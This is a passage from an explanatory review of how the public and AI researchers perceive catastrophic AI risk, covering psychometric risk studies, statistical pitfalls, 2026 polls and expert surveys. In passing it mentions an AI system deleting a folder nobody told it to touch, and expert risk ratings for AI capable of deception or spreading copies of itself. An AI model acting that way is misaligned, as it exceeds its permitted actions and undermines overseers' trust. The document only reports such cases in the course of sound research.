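# What shapes public and expert perceptions of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

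## Three explanations of a risk rating

Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, as stated in answer to a question. Even among specialists, estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence range from practically zero to near certainty. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for the work on neural networks that led to today's AI systems. In July 2023 Bengio gave a probability of around 20 per cent that AI turns out catastrophically. By April 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had given a figure at least 2,000 times lower, less than 0.01 per cent, and ranked the danger below that of an asteroid.

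Some of that gap may come from the wording of the question. Bengio's figure included harm that people do with AI as well as harm that AI does by itself, and he based it partly on a 50 per cent chance that AI matches human abilities within a decade. If his interviewer had asked only about a world that already has such AI, the same reasoning would have produced a much higher number. Still, wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.01 and 20 per cent, and most of it is presumably a real difference in judgement between two people who know the same literature.

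Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger. Studies put the threshold in different places, so a figure means little without its definition. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term is a half-joking shorthand that spread from online forums into newspapers in 2023. People who quote a P(doom) often don't say which outcomes count, by what date, or whether the figure assumes that someone builds human-level AI. General worry about AI is a separate measure, since a person can worry a great deal about jobs or faked videos and still put the probability of extinction close to zero.

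One possible source of the gap is objective exposure, meaning contact with AI or its harms that a researcher can measure without asking how the person feels about it. Examples include an occupation, a log of use, or a documented AI failure in the person's own work. If exposure drives ratings, people with similar histories should give similar answers. Exposure therefore explains little of the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun, who both spent decades building neural networks. It might better explain a difference between a software engineer and someone who has never used a chatbot, although it is hard to predict which of them would rate the risk higher, because contact can make a technology feel familiar but can also leave a person with memories of its failures.

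Subjective perception is how a hazard appears to a person, including whether they dread it and whether it seems new, controllable or useful. Two engineers who have logged the same number of hours using AI may perceive it quite differently.

Another explanation is traits, lasting dispositions that are not about AI, such as neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) or risk aversion. If traits explain the ratings, people who rate AI as more dangerous than others do should also tend to rate other hazards as more dangerous.

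### Where the approach came from

The idea that how a hazard looks to people affects how they rate its risk comes from research on other technologies. Professional risk assessors usually treat a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude, according to the review of theories of risk in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018). Lay people also consider other things, since nuclear power often feels less safe to them than cars, which kill and injure far more people every year.

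To find out what else goes into the judgement, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some respondents judged risks, others benefits. The risk group gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that a 20 meant twice the risk of dying. Everyone then scored each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

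- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far skill or care protects the person
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

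In the psychometric paradigm, people score hazards on such qualities, and researchers use the scores to explain the risk ratings. Its founders wanted to know why lay people and experts rank the same hazards differently. Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that this question matters in practice because officials who don't understand how people think about risk may write well-intended policies that fail.

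The nine scales overlap a good deal. Hazards that seem new, for example, also tend to seem poorly understood. Researchers therefore run a factor analysis, which finds scales whose scores rise and fall together across the hazards and combines each group into a single score. Two groups appear repeatedly, called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects, hard to observe, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. In 1978, nuclear power scored very high on both.

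*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study in 2013, using responses from 75 Americans recruited through an online labour market, 33 of whom judged risks. The risk ranking of the 30 hazards had barely changed in 35 years, and the same two factors emerged. But lack of control was now clearly part of the dread factor, which it had not been in 1978, and nuclear power had dropped to tenth place on the unknown factor. More dreaded hazards received higher risk ratings, as the theory predicts, but hazards that scored as more unknown received lower ones, because the hazards rated riskiest included handguns, smoking and police work, whose dangers are well known. People therefore don't necessarily see a new and mysterious technology as riskier, and any study of AI has to test whether they do in its case.

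### Correlation, regression and variance explained

Almost every study of why people differ uses the same few statistics. One is the correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (perfect agreement). The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reports from several of his own studies that people who know more about a hazard tend to judge it smaller, with a correlation of perhaps 0.2 in size. This tendency is real but weak, so plenty of well-informed people are still alarmed and plenty of poorly informed people are calm.

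Squaring a correlation gives R², the share of variance explained. Variance is the usual measure of how much ratings differ, calculated as the average squared distance from the mean rating. A correlation of 0.2 gives an R² of 0.04, so knowledge accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in perceived risk. Some of the remaining 96 per cent is noise.

Regression does the same job with several predictors at once. The researcher looks for the weights that bring a formula as close as possible to the ratings people actually gave:

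rating = a + b₁ × exposure + b₂ × perception + b₃ × trait + error

Each weight b gives the change in the rating that goes with one more unit of that predictor while the others stay fixed, which is what researchers mean by "controlling for" the others. The error is whatever the formula misses. R² then compares the misses with the original spread:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the ratings)

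R² is 0 if the formula does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if it predicts every rating exactly. (An "adjusted" R² subtracts a little for each extra predictor, since even useless predictors improve the fit slightly by chance.) The word "explained" can mislead, because R² measures how well one set of answers predicts another, and two answers can be correlated without either causing the other.

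An R² also depends on what varies. In the 2013 replication, dread and unknown risk together had an adjusted R² of 0.60, and all nine scales had 0.82. Those figures are high, but they measure variation among 30 hazards, with each hazard's ratings averaged over the whole group. The scales therefore help explain why handguns get a higher rating than food colouring. They explain very little about why one person rates a hazard higher than another person does, because averaging removes those differences. *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"* (Marris, Langford and colleagues, 1997) raised this problem with the early work, which seemed to treat dread or novelty as properties of the hazard itself.

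The psychometric model explains less of the variance in individual answers than in averaged ones. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, put the share at only around 20 per cent in raw data. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, pointed out that earlier critics had usually both stopped averaging and switched from asking why hazards differ to asking why people differ. Their study in Santiago, Chile, separated these two changes and found that each lowered the variance explained by roughly similar amounts. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports, however, that the classic factors have more explanatory power for single participants than researchers had previously thought. Even so, an R² of 0.60 or 0.82 from averaged hazards is the wrong benchmark for explaining why two people disagree about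 one hazard, which is the question about AI.

The percentages that factor analysis produces are also easily confused with the share of variance in risk ratings that the qualities explain. *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers* (Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 360 workers at phosphate mines in Jordan and Egypt about eight hazards of the job. Dread and unknown risk accounted for 73.5 per cent of the variance in the scores on the qualities, which means only that two numbers summarise the scales fairly well. When the researchers used the qualities to predict how risky individual workers thought the hazards were, the three best predictors explained a little over 35 per cent of the variance, and this is the figure that bears on disagreement between people. The abstract nevertheless presents 73 per cent as variance in "workers' risk perception".

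### Why the order of entry matters

Suppose a researcher surveys a thousand people about the risk of an AI catastrophe and measures their exposure to AI, their perception of it and their personality traits. She adds these groups of predictors to a regression one at a time and records how much R² rises at each step. Exposure goes in first and explains 6 per cent of the variance. Perception then adds 30 percentage points and traits add 2, for a total of 38 per cent. She concludes that perception matters enormously and that personality hardly matters.

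A colleague takes the same data and enters traits first. Now traits explain 9 per cent.

| Order of entry (invented data) | Exposure | Perception | Traits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure, perception, traits | 6 | 30 | 2 | 38 |
| Traits, exposure, perception | 5 | 24 | 9 | 38 |

Both researchers' arithmetic is correct, and they analyse the same answers and explain the same total variance. The share attributed to each group of predictors depends on the order of entry because the groups overlap. In this invented sample, anxious people also tend to find AI dreadful, so either traits or perception could account for some of the variance in risk ratings, and the analysis attributes that shared variance to whichever is entered first. Traits alone explain 9 per cent of the variance, but 7 of those percentage points are shared with exposure or perception, and only 2 are unique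 to traits. If the three groups of predictors were uncorrelated, the order would make no difference.

Something similar happened with real data in the replication of the 1978 study. In the original, dread and the likelihood of a fatal outcome were the only two of the nine qualities that correlated significantly with perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found strong correlations for both when they tested each quality separately, but neither made a detectable contribution once all nine were in the regression together. Dread still mattered to people, but it correlated at about 0.7 with catastrophic potential, lack of control and severity, which left little for dread alone to predict, and a regression on only 30 hazards had little data to detect it. Dread could therefore seem central to perceived risk or irrelevant to it, depending on whether a reader saw only the simple correlations or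 only the final regression.

A study that reports only one order of entry therefore shows one of several ways to divide the credit among the predictors. It is more useful to report both what each predictor explains alone and what it adds when entered last. For traits in the invented example, those figures are 9 and 2.

### When perception is the channel

Statistics alone can't determine what to do with the shared 7 points, because the right answer depends on what causes what. If anxiousness makes people see AI as dreadful, and this makes them rate the risk high, then perception is a mediator, the channel through which the trait acts. If it is the only channel, the correlation between trait and rating equals the trait's correlation with perception multiplied by perception's correlation with the rating. For example, if those correlations are 0.5 and 0.6, the trait correlates with the rating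 at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and explains 9 per cent of the variance. Adding perception to the regression then reduces the trait's contribution to exactly zero, even though the trait caused the perception.

Anxious people do fear AI more, and the regression shows only that traits affect this fear through perception. "Traits have no effect once we control for perception" would accurately report that result, but it would be badly misleading as an answer to whether anxious people fear AI more.

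A regression can hide the effect of exposure in the same way. A programmer who watches an AI system delete a folder that nobody told it to touch may decide that such systems are harder to control, and so raise her estimate of catastrophic risk. If the regression already includes perceived control, experiences like hers may seem to add nothing. Exposure can also have opposing effects. If daily use makes AI feel familiar but also shows its failures, the two effects can offset each other and leave almost no overall correlation between use and perceived risk.

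Anxious people may also pick the high end of any scale, whether they are rating dread or risk. Dread would then have no effect on the risk rating, and some of the 24 or 30 points attributed to perception in the invented example would be due to the trait. The researcher *should* then control for the trait before drawing conclusions about perception. A one-off survey can produce the same correlations under either explanation. An experiment that randomly varies people's exposure, or a study that follows the same people over time, is more likely to distinguish between them.

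### Asking the same question twice

Perception tends to explain a large share of the variation in risk ratings, but this may be because the survey questions overlap. If people rate how much they dread AI and, a minute later, how risky it is, a high correlation may show little more than that the two questions measure nearly the same thing.

This objection applies quite literally to the 1978 scales. Respondents rated risk by considering the risk of dying from an activity, and severity by how likely a mishap was to be fatal. But the risk of dying is the chance of a mishap multiplied by the chance that the mishap kills, so severity is one of the two factors that make up the risk it is supposed to explain. Voluntariness and newness are less vulnerable to this objection, since a hazard can be new without being deadly.

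Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) encountered the problem in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, which compared the psychometric scales with cultural theory. Cultural theory holds that people's views on how society should run, such as whether they favour hierarchy or equality, determine which dangers they fear. Among 129 residents of Norwich, England, the psychometric qualities explained far more of the variance in risk perceptions than cultural outlook did. The researchers qualified this result because the psychometric qualities refer directly to the risks. Opinions about social equality don't refer to any hazard, so cultural outlook was at a large disadvantage in the comparison.

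A study of many hazards can partly avoid this problem by having one group score dread and another judge risk. The replication unintentionally came close to this, because some people judged benefits instead of risks before scoring the nine qualities. Their average scores were almost the same as those of people who had just judged risks, and only one of 270 differed by more than a point. So at least for those averages, the dread and control scores don't seem to have echoed a risk rating given a few minutes earlier.

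Researchers can't use that remedy to study why two people disagree about AI, because each person has to answer both questions. They can instead ask the questions days or weeks apart, or ask about qualities that don't mention harm, such as how new AI seems or who appears to be in charge of it. A correlation of 0.3 between perceived novelty and a stated probability of catastrophe would be more informative than one of 0.7 between "AI frightens me" and "AI is dangerous".

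## How high the public and AI experts rate catastrophic risk

In September and October 2026, American pollsters asked several times whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share of Americans who were alarmed ranged from 17 to 73 per cent, depending on the question and which answers count as alarm. Because the range is so wide, it makes sense to distinguish between the questions before comparing respondents.

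### Polls of the American public

The high figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. It includes everyone who was very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The low figure is from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September. In that poll, 17 per cent described the risk as "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post falls in between, with a third of adults seeing a high risk of extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

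| Poll | What people rated | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| ABC News, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | high 33% |

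A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may reasonably be "somewhat concerned", since everyone's life is at stake. Without the milder answers, the poll results are much closer: 38 per cent were very concerned, 37 per cent told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain, and 33 per cent called it high in the ABC poll. So about a third of American adults, perhaps slightly more, seem to have been seriously alarmed in the autumn of 2026. Different people answered each poll, though, and the same person might not have given all three answers. The heads of several AI companies had also just warned the public about their own technology, which may have raised the figures.

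Respondents chose from verbal ratings, so none of these figures is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, often called P(doom). One respondent may call a 2 per cent risk "moderate" and another may use the same word for 30 per cent. Some who chose "almost certain" presumably wanted to express strong alarm and would give a lower number if asked for a probability.

The ABC poll is useful because people rated extinction alongside four other dangers, and extinction came last. Some 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent of growing inequality. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction or that Americans worry more about hackers and jobs. The poll is also among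 the better ones technically. A syndicated copy of the article, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, gives the sample as 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel, which means that Ipsos picks members at random rather than letting people sign themselves up. Several questions went to only half the sample.

How many people say they worry about AI acting on its own also depends on whether the poll makes them choose between that and human misuse of AI. Quinnipiac made respondents choose, and 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The 33 per cent excludes people who worry about both but worry more about misuse. YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both dangers for CBS on 16–18 September without making them pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*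 reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use AI to harm others.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. Only 39 per cent saw a negative effect on society in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, because about half of that sample was unsure or gave no answer.

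Pollsters can avoid some of this problem by repeating a question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and in September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. A difference in wording between two polls can't easily explain a rise in only one group.

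In Russia, the firm Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science polled 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November 2026 about whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18 per cent called the fears definitely justified and 41 per cent rather justified, which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60 per cent". Agreement rose with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. The question measures something slightly different again, since a person can find a fear reasonable without sharing it, and losing control of AI need not mean extinction.

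### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suggest that existential risk is not the main worry of most AI researchers. Their survey, which they believe to be the largest of AI researchers so far, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers named existential risk.

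The team sampled researchers who had written AI papers posted to an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these researchers and included 4,260 in the analysis. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who opened the survey; 5.3 per cent finished it. About 77 per cent of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the results mainly describe academics rather than AI developers in companies.

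O'Donovan and colleagues sorted written responses from 3,718 people into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse through error or poor judgement (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come from how people use it.

The 3.4 per cent figure depends on how one draws the categories. One respondent's answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category for disempowerment (1.0 per cent), although permanent disempowerment is also an existential risk. Another respondent, who thought that artificial general intelligence was approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety", was counted under safety (1.6 per cent). Alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and advanced AI (2.0 per cent) were separate categories too. Counting all five as worries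 about powerful AI getting out of control gives 12 per cent at most, and somewhat less if the overlaps are large, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some of the malicious use that people feared may also have been catastrophic in scale. So 3.4 per cent is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, but even 12 per cent is a small minority, and the finding that no single worry dominates still seems sound.

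### Which researchers name existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared subgroups, using a test for the difference between two percentages. The test divides the gap by the typical gap that chance would produce in groups of that size:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the share in both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

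The most relevant split was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the team did not define but which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Of the researchers, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5 per cent of the believers and 1 per cent of the non-believers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 5), assuming the people who answered the open question split over AGI in the same way as the whole sample. Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of believers and 10 per cent of non-believers.

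Researchers who don't expect AGI unsurprisingly don't fear it. Less predictably, those who do expect it were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting very powerful AI seems to go with more fear in some researchers and more enthusiasm in others, or both in the same person. Even among those who expect AGI, 95 per cent named some other worry first.

The remaining differences were smaller and had less to do with catastrophe. Eight per cent of women named bias, against 4 per cent of men. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to worry about hype (7 per cent against 4) and jobs (9 against 7), and to think that the public worries too much about AI. With 51 categories and five ways of dividing the sample, there were about 250 possible comparisons, and chance alone would make about a dozen significant at the 5 per cent level. The AGI result is too strong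 to explain this way, but the two-point gap over jobs could be due to chance.

### A worry, a concern and a probability

A person's answers to different survey questions can be consistent and still give rather different pictures of her views. For example, a researcher might put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 10 per cent and be nearly sure that faked videos will distort the next election in her country. She might write "misinformation" in O'Donovan's text box, tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival, and answer "10 per cent" when asked for a number.

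When people name their top worry, each can choose only one, so everyone could choose misinformation and still think extinction quite likely. People may also choose a worry because it is happening now or because they think their own field could fix it.

People's stated concern about a harm reflects how likely they think it is, how severe it would be, and how they feel about it. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sincerely answer "very concerned" and "not concerned at all".

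Probabilities share a scale, so one person's 5 per cent can be compared with another's 20. But most people have no practice putting numbers on events that have never happened. They tend to choose round figures, and some say 50 per cent when they mean they have no idea.

AI Impacts, a research group with a focus on existential risk, has asked AI researchers to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a series of surveys. In 2023 it recruited 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it invited. It randomly assigned them different versions of the question. One version concerned the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent for a second version, which added a limit of 100 years.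 It was 10 per cent for a third, which narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI.

Taken literally, these answers contradict each other, because the chance of extinction by one route can't be higher than the chance of extinction by any route. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, and terrorists using AI to make a plague is another. One likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. Round numbers also exaggerate the effect. When most people choose between 1, 5 and 10, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

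The averages, at roughly 14 to 19 per cent, were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2024, 3.4 per cent of a different sample named existential risk as their main worry. The two results are compatible, since a large share of AI researchers apparently see extinction as a real possibility but very few worry about it more than anything else.

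### The dispute over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions are poorly founded. They argue that by asking for forecasts, AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, the results reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and the format leaves no room for someone who would describe the danger in other terms. They also cite an old finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those slightly further from it.

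Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, defended its methods in a 2024 FAQ. She and her co-authors had already conceded in their report on the survey that specialists often forecast badly and that their respondents had no known talent for it. They argue that society has to act on educated guesses about AI anyway, and that guesses from people who know the field are worth collecting.

The criticism seems fair when applied to a headline that gives only the median. It is weaker when applied to the question itself, because the full set of answers, from close to zero to well over 50 per cent, shows disagreement about extinction better than a list of top worries can. An open question can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who puts it at 15 per cent and worries more about jobs. But it also doesn't prompt anyone to think about extinction. Asking about the end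 of humanity may suggest to respondents that the idea deserves a serious number, and it is hard to know how much of the 5 per cent is due to that.

### The specialists' estimates for the next five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much more alarming probabilities. They come from a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers in the next round. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 specialists from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries.

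For each of 24 types of risk, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, with no new safeguards, the panel on average put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development or spreading copies of itself. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0 per cent, and the concentration of power at 18.0 per cent. If practical and cost-effective safeguards were adopted, the panel still put the chance above 10 per cent for five risks and at 5 per cent or more for all 24.

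"Catastrophic" covers much less severe harm here than in the AI Impacts questions. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. These are not obviously equivalent, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The financial threshold was $10 billion in the pilot, and the team raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. A specialist could therefore expect a catastrophe by this definition while thinking extinction very unlikely. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but those were for disasters that kill at least 800 million people.

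Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance of a catastrophe, and it cannot be calculated from the 18 separate estimates without knowing how the risks are related. The risks are not independent, because an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could bring on several others. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 21 per cent. If they were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The results are consistent with almost any figure between those two.

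The figures are also averages, and the specialists disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. If four people in five said 5 per cent and the fifth said 60, the average would be 16 per cent, which none of them had estimated.

Each step in deciding who rated the risks probably favoured people who take them seriously. To qualify for the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who dismiss the danger are unlikely to spend years working on it. The team can trace 163 of the 272 panellists to direct invitations and nominations by colleagues, a fifth of those it approached in these ways. The others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Each specialist then rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between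 34 and 163 people rated any one risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this selection problem, and add that subject specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

The specialists on the panel also each picked the three risks that concerned them most, and these weren't simply the ones they rated as most severe. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent, and also ranked near the top for severity. But over-reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and only twentieth for severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks when picking concerns.

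### Comparing experts with the public

Researchers are more positive than the public on general questions about AI. Only 9 per cent of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but the team found no substantial differences when it checked the UK-based researchers separately.

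The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar gap in a report from April 2025. It surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States and a national sample of adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. About half the public was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 15 per cent of the experts were. Both groups wanted more regulation.

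These questions measure general outlook, not catastrophic risk. In O'Donovan's comparison, researchers and the public differed mostly about benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public. Both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. A scientist with that view could say that the benefits outweigh the risks and still put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent.

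Experts can therefore seem more or less worried than the public, depending on whom a survey recruits. Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Suppose that 40 per cent of the researchers who took part in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, so the share among everyone invited could be as low as 6 per cent if none of the non-respondents agreed, or as high as 91 per cent if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. But worried researchers might be more willing than others to answer questions about the future of AI, or less willing because they are tired of them, and we can't tell which from the responses alone.

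## Ratings of dread, novelty and benefit

Polls measure how alarmed people are about AI, but they rarely show which features of AI alarm them. Researchers use psychometric studies to try to identify those features.

### From ratings to a map

Averaging everyone's scores gives a grid with one row per hazard and one column per scale. Nine columns are hard to picture, so researchers combine them using factor analysis or a close relative, principal component analysis. The second method looks for the weighted sum of the nine scales that spreads the hazards out as much as possible:

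position = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is the number of standard deviations (roughly, typical distances from the average) by which a hazard's average rating on one scale is above or below the average for all the hazards. Each w is the weight of that scale. If a hazard is 2 standard deviations above average on dread, 1 above average on fatality and average on everything else, and both weights are 0.4, its position is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. Plotting the two positions against each other gives the map, and people see hazards that are close together on it in similar ways.

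Most such maps cover a few dozen hazards. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) maps 1,004, called the Basel Risk Norms, which range from vaccination to nuclear energy and include artificial intelligence. Online, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the hazards are, and another 2,360 each scored 20 hazards on the nine qualities. Because different people rated the risk and the qualities, nobody could simply copy their own risk rating when scoring dread.

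Two components explained almost 80 per cent of the variance in the nine scales, and the first accounted for most of it. The first component combined dread, fatality and similar qualities, and correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second explained only slightly more variance than the third, fourth or fifth. It also didn't match the traditional "unknown" factor very well, because ratings of whether a hazard is new and whether people know about it were related at least as closely to the first component as to the second. Dread and novelty are therefore less separate in a large set of hazards than the classic two-factor map suggests.

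Hussain and colleagues fitted a formula to the nine scales and tested it on hazards they had left out of the fitting. It explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in average risk ratings. A model that used only the words people associate with each hazard's name explained 74.9 per cent. Combining these associations with the nine scales raised the figure to 91.0 per cent, so the scales miss something about how people perceive hazards, and part of what they miss seems to be emotional tone.

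The norms are of limited use for placing AI on this map. The team finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, so they reflect opinion from before most people had used a chatbot. Respondents also saw only a word or two for each hazard. One person may have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean software that recommends films, and another an army of robots. It is hard to know how either of them decided whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed.

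Asking about particular uses of AI makes the answers easier to interpret. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 Swiss adults in March 2025 how high the risks would be if something went wrong in each of 17 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 25 for composing a song to 72 for making a medical diagnosis, with court judgments and driving a car at 71. Among equally objective tasks, people wanted less AI involvement in those they considered riskier. But a wrong diagnosis harms one patient, and none of the 17 tasks involved society-wide harm.

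### Germans and AI experts on 71 scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues did include such harm in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal AI & Society in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

The public sample consisted of 1,100 people from a commercial panel, chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender, social position and region. The researchers recruited 119 academic AI experts through their own contacts, published email addresses and referrals. Most worked in Germany, and many were junior researchers; half had at most five years' experience in AI. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the others said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

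Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 statements and rated them on five six-point scales:

- how likely the development is within ten years
- how risky it is for the respondent personally
- how harmful it is for society
- how useful it is
- how positive or negative it would be if it came true, which the researchers call its value

Dread and novelty are missing from this list, so the study fits the psychometric paradigm only loosely. The researchers also dropped the question about society from their analysis because its answers correlated very strongly with those about personal risk. That was statistically reasonable, but it removed the scale closest to catastrophic risk.

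All answers were converted to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood score of 12.7 is slightly on the "will happen" side of zero and doesn't mean a 12.7 per cent chance.

| Average over all scenarios | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

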